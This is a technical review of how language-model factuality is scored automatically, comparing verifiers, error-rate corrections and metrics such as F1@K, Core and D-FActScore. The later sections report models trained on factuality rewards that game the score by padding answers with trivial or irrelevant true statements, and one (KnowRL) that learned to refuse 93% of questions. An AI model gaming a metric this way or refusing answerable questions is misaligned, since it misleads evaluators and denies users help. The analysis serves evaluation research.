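The human labels also depend on Wikipedia, whereas SAFE searches the web. If SAFE found Hibo Wardere's memoir, which Wikipedia didn't mention, and accepted the claim about it, the comparison would count a correct verdict as a disagreement. Agreement therefore depends on both how well SAFE judges evidence and how similar the two sources are.

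Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether repeated searching improves verdicts. They used the same small 9-billion-parameter language model to check claims in several ways. The simplest was a single search using the claim itself. Another added a follow-up search if the model thought the evidence was insufficient. In a third, the model wrote up to three questions and searched for each one. The last was an agent that chose its own searches and which passages to read.

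| Procedure | FEVER accuracy (%) | FEVER 2.0 accuracy (%) | AVeriTeC accuracy (%) | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | About 1 |
| Single search, run again | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 | About 1 |
| Follow-up searches | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| List of questions | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

Repeating the single search changed its accuracy by two to five points, about as much as any of the more elaborate procedures did. The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is the most promising result, but with only 100 claims it could be due to chance.

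On 714 further claims about Wikipedia content, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%. The agent gave the verifier complete evidence for 233 of 488 claims, compared with 309 for the single search. Its extra searches sometimes found the right passages, but it didn't always include them in its final selection.

This is decent evidence that a small model gains little from searching repeatedly in a fixed collection. It doesn't rule out a benefit for SAFE, which searches the live web, or for the much stronger models now available.

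More searching also can't help if nobody has published the answer. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that Google's short extracts had left unresolved and opened the full web pages. This settled one claim, about a piece of Google software. Two others were too vague to check. For the remaining 12, the researchers searched further by hand and found only one piece of evidence, a weak contradiction of a claim about batteries.

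### What a "not enough information" label would change

MedScore's "True" and "False" verdicts don't distinguish claims that the passages contradict from claims that they don't address. Adding a third label, "not enough information", would separate the two.

The treatment of inconclusive claims can change a score greatly. In Song and colleagues' check of 320 claims, search results supported 55%, contradicted only nine claims, and were inconclusive for the rest. Excluding the inconclusive claims would raise the score from 55% to 95%. The real accuracy could be anywhere from 55%, if every inconclusive claim were false, to 97%, if every one were true. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category because so few were contradicted.

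A third label would not change the score if it were still calculated as a share of all claims, but it would make the score easier to interpret. For MedScore with five passages, a rough breakdown would be 67% supported, at least 23% without direct evidence and at most 10% rejected for other reasons. A doctor reviewing the answers could start with the contradicted claims, which are more likely to be errors, and send those without direct evidence for another search.

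The label would still need a rule for when a page's failure to mention something counts as evidence against a claim. If an actress's page has a full list of her films, a missing film is good evidence that she wasn't in it. The fact-checkers in the FActScore study also rejected a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, because his page didn't mention any donations. That is much weaker evidence, since an encyclopedia could easily leave out donations.

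Verifiers may not use the "not enough information" label reliably either. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system on 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had given that label. When the system searched only a small set of annotated passages, which often had nothing on the claim's subject, it gave the label to 49 of them. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it gave the label to only 14 and marked almost all the others "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not check whether the extra pages justified any of those verdicts, but the results suggest that a verifier is more likely to use the label when the passages are plainly off the subject than when they are related to the claim but don't settle it.

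## Judging each claim, and what judging errors do to the score

After the search returns passages, the verifier can still reject a true claim or accept a false one. The first mistake lowers the score and the second raises it, so a verifier that makes many of both can still produce an accurate average. Whether the mistakes cancel depends on how accurate the text is, and today's text-generating models make far fewer errors than the ones researchers used to test the first verifiers.

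### FActScore's four verifiers

Min and colleagues tried four ways of judging a claim automatically:

- **No context.** A language model receives the claim and the question "True or False?" and answers from memory.
- **Retrieval plus model.** The model first receives five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page, then the claim and the same question.
- **Masked-token probability.** Software hides the words of the claim one token at a time. A model that fills blanks by looking for matching text estimates how likely each hidden token is, and the claim passes if the average is high enough.
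- **Both combined.** The claim passes only if retrieval plus model and masked-token probability both accept it.

The combination helps when a model relies on a stereotype over the evidence. The prompted model accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian even when given passages to check, apparently because of his name. The masked-token method rejected the claim, using a passage that describes him as a Canadian architect.

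Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing answers, which worked worse. For the true claim that Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job, got the answer "Vice President" and rejected the claim, although he was both.

The table shows how far each verifier's score was from the human score, in percentage points. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model trained to follow instructions.

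| Verifier | InstructGPT's biographies (human score 42.5) | ChatGPT's biographies (58.3) | PerplexityAI's biographies (71.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inst-LLaMA, no context | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 |
| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 |
| Masked-token probability | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval, combined with masked-token | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no context | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 |
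| ChatGPT with retrieval | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval, combined with masked-token | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 |

The FActScore paper reports an error rate below 2%, but no single verifier in the table achieves that on all three systems. The figure holds only if the evaluator picks the best verifier for each system, which requires the human scores that the verifier is supposed to replace. For a new model, Min and colleagues recommend running the two best variants and reporting how well they correlate.

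A small error in the average score is also weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. Tossing a coin for every claim gives a score of 50, which is off by 7.5 points for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. Both errors are smaller than those of Inst-LLaMA with retrieval.

### Why the best judge of single claims had a worse average

ChatGPT with retrieval was the best of these verifiers at finding unsupported claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, its F1 for those claims was 80.2, compared with 70.5 for the combined Inst-LLaMA verifier. But it overestimated the average score by 6.8 points, while the combined verifier was off by 0.4.

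The published F1 values and scores make it possible to estimate roughly how many mistakes of each kind lie behind these averages. (The estimates are approximate because F1 pools all claims while the score averages over biographies.)

| Per 1,000 claims in ChatGPT's biographies | Combined Inst-LLaMA verifier | ChatGPT with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | about 120 | about 40 |
| False claims accepted | about 125 | about 110 |
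| Total mistakes | about 245 | about 150 |
| Effect on the score | close to zero | about 7 points too high |

The combined verifier made many more mistakes than ChatGPT, but they happened to cancel out in the average score. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting false claims, as Min and colleagues also report. ChatGPT's verdicts are therefore more useful for listing errors to fix, even though the combined verifier gave the better average.

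### How the bias depends on the text

Let $p$ be the true share of correct claims in a text, $t$ the rate at which the verifier accepts true claims and $f$ the rate at which it accepts false ones. The verifier accepts $t$ of the true claims and $f$ of the rest, so the expected score is

$$S = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, which is close to what the estimates above imply for the combined verifier on ChatGPT's biographies. If 60% of a text's claims are true, the score is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$, which is correct. If 95% are true, the score is $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.775$, which is 17.5 points too low.

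| True share of correct claims (%) | Score with $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.3$ (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +30 |
| 30 | 45 | +15 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 |
| 95 | 77.5 | −17.5 |
| 100 | 80 | −20 |

The score is correct at only one level of accuracy, which follows from setting $S = p$:

$$p^* = \frac{f}{1 - t + f}$$

Texts below this level score too high and those above it score too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same result for language models that mark whole answers as correct or incorrect. In their example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so the break-even point is 75%.

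FActScore's validation used systems whose human scores ranged from 42.5 to 71.5. The combined verifier's break-even point on ChatGPT's biographies was about 59%, almost the same as ChatGPT's true score, which explains the tiny error. The error would therefore probably be much larger on a model that is right 95% of the time.

Judging errors also shrink the differences between models' scores. Each one-point increase in the share of claims that are true raises the score by only $t - f$ points, or half a point in this example. If a model improves from 90% to 95% true claims, its score rises from 75% to 77.5%.

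The list of rejected claims also becomes less useful for finding errors as models improve. Out of 1,000 claims that are 95% true, this verifier would reject 190 true ones and 35 false ones, so about five in six rejections would be false alarms.

### Correcting the score

If $t$ and $f$ are known, solving the formula for $p$ recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{S - f}{t - f}$$

For the score of 77.5%, this gives $(0.775 - 0.3)/0.5 = 0.95$. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It works only if $t$ is larger than $f$, since a verifier that accepts true and false claims equally often gives the same score whatever $p$ is.

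To estimate $t$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of claims that the verifier has also judged, with enough true claims to estimate $t$ and enough false ones to estimate $f$. Both rates depend on the decomposition, the reference corpus and the search as well as on the verifier, because the verifier usually rejects a true claim when the search finds no evidence for it. If any of these changes, the rates have to be estimated again.

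Uncertainty in the two rates carries over to the corrected score. With $n$ scored claims, $m_1$ labelled true claims and $m_0$ labelled false claims, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{S(1-S)}{n} + \dfrac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{m_1} + \dfrac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(t-f)^2}$$

The division by $(t-f)^2$ makes weak verifiers expensive to correct. Take the text that is 95% true, and suppose that people label 100 true and 100 false claims to estimate the rates. Even with an unlimited number of scored claims, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points. If people instead labelled 200 of the text's own claims, chosen at random, and ignored the verifier, the margin would be about 3 points. (Both figures treat claims as independent, which claims from the same response are not.)

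Part of the problem is that half of the labels went to false claims, which hardly matter when a text is 95% true. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then using its error rates to decide how many more true and false claims to label. But a better verifier helps more. With $t = 0.98$ and $f = 0.05$, the same 200 labels would reduce the margin to about 3 points, no worse than direct labelling.

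*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, uses the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones ($t = 0.871$) and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar ($f = 0.032$). The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and state that this assumes the same error rates across all of those pairs.

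### When the correction makes things worse

Correction saves the most labelling if evaluators can estimate $t$ and $f$ once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that reusing them is valid even when the new model is much more or less accurate, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. This condition fails if the judge misses one model's mistakes more often than another's.

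Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the condition on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives $t - f$, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject | Judge | $t - f$ on Gemma's answers | $t - f$ on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
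| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one set of error rates for both models could even reverse the comparison, and in one case the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $t - f$ separately for each model before sharing any rates, which requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

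The FActScore data seem to have the same problem. By the same rough estimate, ChatGPT with retrieval accepted about 16% of the false claims in InstructGPT's biographies but about 26% of those in ChatGPT's. Using the rates from InstructGPT's biographies ($t = 0.90$, $f = 0.16$) to correct the score of 65.1% for ChatGPT's biographies would give about 66%, which is further from the human score of 58.3% than the uncorrected score.

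Another method, PPI++, avoids sharing rates. It starts from the human-labelled accuracy of a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts that figure according to how the judge's score on all the answers differs from its score on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, while those from shared rates often missed it. However, PPI++ needs new human labels for each model.

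### Open models as verifiers

Lage and Ostermann repeated FActScore's test with four freely downloadable models as verifiers. They used the 2023 human labels and the retrieval-plus-model method.

| Verifier | Score for InstructGPT | Score for ChatGPT | Score for PerplexityAI | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
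| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |

Gemma had the smallest total error, 12.2 points over the three systems, and Olmo the largest, 55.6. All four ranked the systems correctly but made the gap between them much too small.

The formula predicts this pattern. Gemma scored the least accurate system 6.3 points too high and the most accurate one 4.2 points too low. Qwen's score was almost exactly right for InstructGPT and 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Olmo overestimated all three, but by less as the true score rose. With only three systems, other differences between them could also contribute, such as PerplexityAI's copying of search results. Still, a small error on InstructGPT did not guarantee a small error on a more accurate system.

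Lage and Ostermann then used Olmo to split biographies by ten models into claims and Gemma to judge them. Their scores correlated above 0.99 with FActScore's own automatic scores but were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1, compared with 73.1 when ChatGPT was the verifier and 59.9 with the combined Inst-LLaMA verifier. StableLM had the lowest score, 9.2, compared with 17.3 and 16.3 with those two verifiers.

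A correlation this high is compatible with large errors. Because the formula for $S$ is linear, a verifier with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$ on every model would correlate perfectly with the truth while scoring a flawless text at 80%. The ten models also ranged from very poor to fairly good, which makes them easy to rank. The result supports using open models to rank systems that are far apart. It doesn't show that a score of 50 means half of the claims are true, or that the method can separate two strong models.

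### The 2026 audit of VeriScore

Some verifiers instead reject too many claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand, the two annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances on web evidence but only 65% of its rejections. The annotators labelled 300 claims independently without seeing the automatic verdicts, and these percentages cover the 203 claims to which both gave the same usable label.

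These percentages measure how often each verdict was right, whereas $t$ is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and $f$ is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Suppose VeriScore accepts 50 of 100 claims. At the audit's rates, the evidence would support 48.5 of the accepted claims and 17.5 of the rejected ones, or 66 in all. Then $t$ is 48.5/66, or about 0.73, and $f$ is 1.5/34, or about 0.04. The score would be 50%, although the evidence would support 66% of the claims.

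Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because their sample contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, unlike the responses themselves, and because the 203 claims exclude the disputed ones, which are probably the hardest.

The human labels limit how accurate any such audit can be. The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims, counting "cannot tell" as unsupported. VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 75%, about as often as they agreed with each other. Estimated error rates could therefore differ noticeably depending on whose labels are used.

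### How MedScore chose its verifier

Huang and colleagues chose MedScore's verifier with a test that measures only one of the two error rates. They split doctors' original Reddit replies into claims and used three open models to check each claim against the reply it came from. They reasoned that every claim should therefore be true.

| Verifier | Claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.53 |
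| Mistral 7B | 98.35 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99.35 |

MedScore chose Mistral Small 3 because it accepted the most claims. But the test contains no false claims, so a program that always answers "True" would have scored 100%. The test can estimate $t$ but not $f$, which is the more important rate when an accepted error could harm a patient.

Even the estimate of $t$ may not hold in MedScore's normal use. In the test, the evidence was a short reply that contained the claim in similar words, whereas the verifier normally gets ten passages from medical papers and textbooks, which may cover the point indirectly or not at all. Some of the rejections in the test may also have been correct, since the splitter occasionally distorts a sentence.

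The missing rate could change the results a great deal. If $t$ is 0.99 and 70% of an answer's claims are true, the score is about 71% when $f$ is 0.05 and 78% when $f$ is 0.3. Huang and colleagues could have estimated $f$ with little effort by altering some claims, for instance by changing a dose or reversing a recommendation, and counting how many the verifier still accepted.

When it judged from its own knowledge, Mistral Small 3 rejected more than half of the claims from FActScore's prompt, which were mostly badly formed. This is some indirect evidence that the model doesn't accept everything.

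In the same test, OpenBioLLM's acceptance rate was 52 points higher than GPT-4o's on those claims and 19 points higher on MedScore's better-formed ones. On PUMA's answers, the gaps were about 45 and 14 points. Without physicians' labels, these gaps don't show which model better distinguishes true medical claims from false ones.

The wording of the question may also affect these rates. The models were told to answer "False" when in doubt if they were judging from their own knowledge, but not if they were checking a claim against documents. Defaulting to "False" should lower both $t$ and $f$, so the two sets of scores differ in more than their source of evidence.

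### Surface cues and the verifier's own knowledge

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) verify claims with a classifier instead of a chatbot. The classifier has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the models that extract the claims, and estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They divide the source into up to 31 overlapping chunks of different sizes and score each claim by subtracting its highest probability of contradiction in any chunk from its highest probability of support. A claim with a highest support of 0.9 and a highest contradiction of 0.2 scores 0.7, and a claim that no chunk addresses scores close to zero.

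The method beat alternatives that use similarly little compute on three of four test sets. But those sets label whole responses, so the accuracy of the classifier's individual verdicts has not been measured.

Small trained verifiers can also respond to wording that has nothing to do with accuracy. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that check a summary against its source. They trained a simple classifier to predict human accuracy labels from surface features, such as how many words the summary shares with the source. Summaries it classified confidently and correctly counted as easy, and those it classified confidently but incorrectly counted as hard. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries. Some of that drop may come from errors in the human labels, since mislabeled summaries would also tend to land in the hard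 group, but further tests pointed to surface cues as well.

In one of these, Ramprasad and Wallace added the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" to summaries. The phrase contains no information, but it raised the scores from most of the small trained metrics by about 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was comparable to the gain from correcting a real error. MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 with the phrase added. MiniCheck and another metric, UniEval, also often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation that left the meaning unchanged.

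These metrics scored summaries rather than short claims, and splitting a text into claims first would probably isolate an added phrase like this one. Sensitivity to negation is more worrying for medical claims, which often say that a drug does not cause an effect or that a patient should not do something.

The sixth metric, a prompt given to GPT-4o-mini, reliably scored corrected summaries higher, and the added phrases barely changed its scores. However, it tended to rely on information from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, along with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but contradicted it. It should have scored the matching summary higher, but it scored the other one higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the wrong summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

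An error rate of 3% is small, but the document given directly to the model deliberately contradicted well-known facts. If a guideline has changed since a medical verifier was trained, the verifier might similarly accept the old recommendation from memory even though the retrieved passages contain the new one.

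## Combining the verdicts into one number

A text can have a high share of supported claims while telling the reader very little, and the problem gets worse when developers train models to raise the score.

### What a plain average rewards

Suppose a model could write 20 claims about someone, with a 95% chance of being right on each of five basic facts, such as nationality, and a 60% chance on each of the other 15. The full biography would contain about 14 true claims and have an expected precision of 0.69. Writing only the five safe claims would raise the expected precision to 0.95, but the reader would get fewer than five true claims on average.

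Refusing difficult prompts can also raise the score, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, and so can making obvious or repeated statements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Milder repetition occurs in ordinary model output. Amatya and colleagues found a biography for which VeriScore credited both the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and the claim that she was "an community leader".

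### F1@K

SAFE's developers introduced F1@K to stop short answers from scoring too well, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. Write $T$ for the number of claims in a response and $S$ for the number that are supported. Precision and an estimate of recall are then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if no claim is supported:

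$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

The choice of $K$ can decide which of two responses scores higher.

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Long | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The short response wins if $K$ is 5 and loses if $K$ is 20. The order changes at about 12.

F1@K can also reward guessing. When a response has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the short response at $K = 20$, that threshold is 30%. Adding ten claims of which only four are true would cut its precision from 0.90 to 0.65 but raise its F1@20 from 0.60 to 0.65. The longer response would be worse for a patient because it would contain six more false statements.

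Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for a given type of prompt. A response's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with values of $K$ from 5 to 29, taken from different groups of models. The untrained model's score fell from 0.442 to 0.331 over that range. The same model came first at every value, so rankings may be more stable than scores.

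*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. This avoids choosing a target, but a model can still increase the count by adding trivia.

*Beyond Precision* replaces $K$ with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Software extracts the facts from documents retrieved for the question, and a language model rates each one for relevance and for how central it is to the subject. Recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list. If three facts have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, an answer that covers only the first has a recall of 0.57, compared with one third if all three were weighted equally.

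The study concludes that current models do better on precision than on recall. All six models did so on biographies and general instructions, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The reference lists were also short, averaging 7 to 11 facts, and could contain only what the search had found. If the retrieved documents don't mention a drug's side effects, omitting them doesn't lower an answer's recall.

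### Core: counting only unique, informative claims

Jiang and colleagues designed Core to deal with trivial and repeated claims. Between decomposition and verification, it selects which claims to keep. No selected claim may imply another, and a minimum share of the selected claims must follow from the sentences they came from. Core chooses the selection with the highest total weight that meets both conditions.

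A claim's weight reflects how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\,\bigl[-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr]$$

$H$ is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and $p(c \mid h)$ is a small model's estimate of how likely claim $c$ is given a statement $h$ from that list. A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of about 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. Core would therefore tend to keep the nested claim about Michael Collins that includes the mission and the year, and drop the one that says he was a pilot. It also discards claims that the list already implies.

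The weights also make it harder to gain credit by listing every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the statement gives one true claim and one false one, so the text scores 0.5. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the text scores 0.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write obvious or repetitive text.

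| Text | Score without Core (%) | Score with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Biographies, scored with FActScore** | | |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| **Medical answers, scored with SAFE** | | |
| Mistral, ordinary | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.6 | 4.2 |
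| Mistral, repetitive | 87.3 | 1.8 |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

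These are good tests of whether Core catches the faults it was designed for, but they don't show whether people would select the same claims. Core also lowered the score of ordinary medical answers by 12 points, the largest drop for ordinary text in any of the tests. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that Core discarded about a third of MedScore's valid claims. Surprise is a poor guide to importance in medicine. Advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain is unsurprising, but a doctor reviewing the answer would want it checked.

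### True claims that add up to a false biography

A text can be misleading even if every claim in it is unique, informative and supported. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama 2 13B, which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Hanley or the other, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, although it describes a person who never existed.

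Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone:

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i}\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{I}[C_i^* \text{ supports } a]$$

Here $A_{y,i}$ is one group of claims and $C_i^*$ is the page matched to it. If a biography seems to be about one man, but four of its six claims fit Hanley the swimmer and two fit only the other Hanley, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A text that clearly introduces both men has two groups, each matched to its own page, so its score isn't lowered for covering both.

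Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people and had language models write biographies from Wikipedia passages. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies by each of three models. ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3 with FActScore to 92.1 with D-FActScore. Llama's fell from 94.8 to 78.4 and that of Tulu, another open model, from 91.9 to 83.2, so Tulu ranked above Llama with D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, but Tulu was better at distinguishing between people with the same name.

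The gaps would be smaller for ordinary names, since the names tested were chosen to cause confusion. The automatic version of D-FActScore also missed many of the errors. It gave Llama 86.4, eight points more than the human annotators did.

True claims can combine into a false text even when no names are mixed up. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but the causal link between them is false, and D-FActScore doesn't check it. A medical answer that attributes a real symptom to the wrong drug could pass in the same way if the splitter separates the symptom from its supposed cause.

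### Responses with no claims

Precision is undefined for a response with no claims, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Evaluators have to exclude the response or give it an arbitrary score, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

When Amatya and colleagues left out responses that contained no claims, the precision of the model they trained with FAITH rose from 0.101 to 0.781. That model answered general instructions with a word or so, which usually left nothing to check. The ratio of the two figures implies that only about one response in eight contained a claim. The higher figure is therefore based on roughly 32 of the 248 responses and is a poor guide to how the model usually answers.

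Excluding empty responses also affects the comparison between MedScore and VeriScore. With GPT-4o as the verifier, VeriScore led MedScore by five points on AskDocsAI, but its score excluded the 44 answers from which it had extracted no claims. Counting those answers as 0 would lower VeriScore's score to about 70% and put MedScore ahead, without changing any verdict.

In the PUMA test of how many claims came from checkable text, MedScore scored higher than VeriScore only because checkable answers without claims received a penalty of −1. If the published averages cover only the answers with claims and those that received the penalty, scoring the penalized answers 0 instead would put VeriScore slightly ahead, at about 67% to 65%.

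No single penalty suits every response that yields zero claims, because the response may be a refusal, an answer like "powder." or a detailed answer that the splitter failed to process. Reporting how often each case occurs, alongside the precision of the remaining responses, would avoid inventing a score for responses without claims.

### Using the score to train models

Developers can also use claim-level scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model can then learn to exploit any weakness in the score.

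Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built a reward from VeriScore's claim counts:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}[\text{judge prefers the response}]$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. The third adds a bonus if a language model rates the response above one from the untrained model. This bonus is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight detail and relevance. Adding 1 to $T$ avoids dividing by zero and discourages very short answers. The first term is 0.50 for a response with one correct claim out of one, and 0.95 for a response with 20 out of 20.

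They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's response was better than the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per response | Responses preferred to the untrained model's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
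| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Precision, relevance and a strong reward for detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The version with the highest precision produced the least preferred responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had added true but general statements barely related to the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer to a question about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and included a disclaimer that the model had few details about him, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

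The relevance bonus largely fixed this, and the researchers made the version with precision and relevance their main model. Its 23-point gain in precision is impressive, but they used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final test. They ran it with different underlying models for the two to reduce the risk of overfitting, but no people checked the responses.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. A response earns 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. In their main comparison, this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a VeriScore reward cut it to 51.7%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows instructions, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and 22.8% with VeriScore's.

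In principle, an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of avoiding contradiction, a response with five claims earns the reward 90% of the time and one with 30 claims only 55%. The researchers limited this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour and by stopping training if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. They report that the model kept nearly the same number of correct claims. But the reward doesn't penalise false claims that the documents don't address, which would be a serious gap in medicine.

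*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a response only if the reference material supports every claim in it. It also includes a penalty based on information density.

### Retesting five training methods

Amatya and colleagues tested whether the reported gains hold up for five such methods, including FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first tried to repeat each method's results in its original setup, either by retraining the model or by testing the released one.

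| Method | What training favours | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Responses with higher precision | Biography FActScore 5.6 points above standard training | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign | Responses whose F1@100 beats the model's own average | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 after retraining; up 2.7 with the released model |
| KnowRL | Correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model |
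| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Short answers suited to what the model seems to know | Precision up 1.2 points, without its retrieval stage | Up 0.3 points |

KnowRL's result seems to hold up, but the accuracy figure leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The training reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so refusing has the higher expected reward unless the model has at least a two-thirds chance of being right.

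FLAME improved factuality less than the original paper reported, and it did not preserve helpfulness as the paper claimed. A judge preferred its responses to those from standard training 38% of the time, compared with 51% in the paper.

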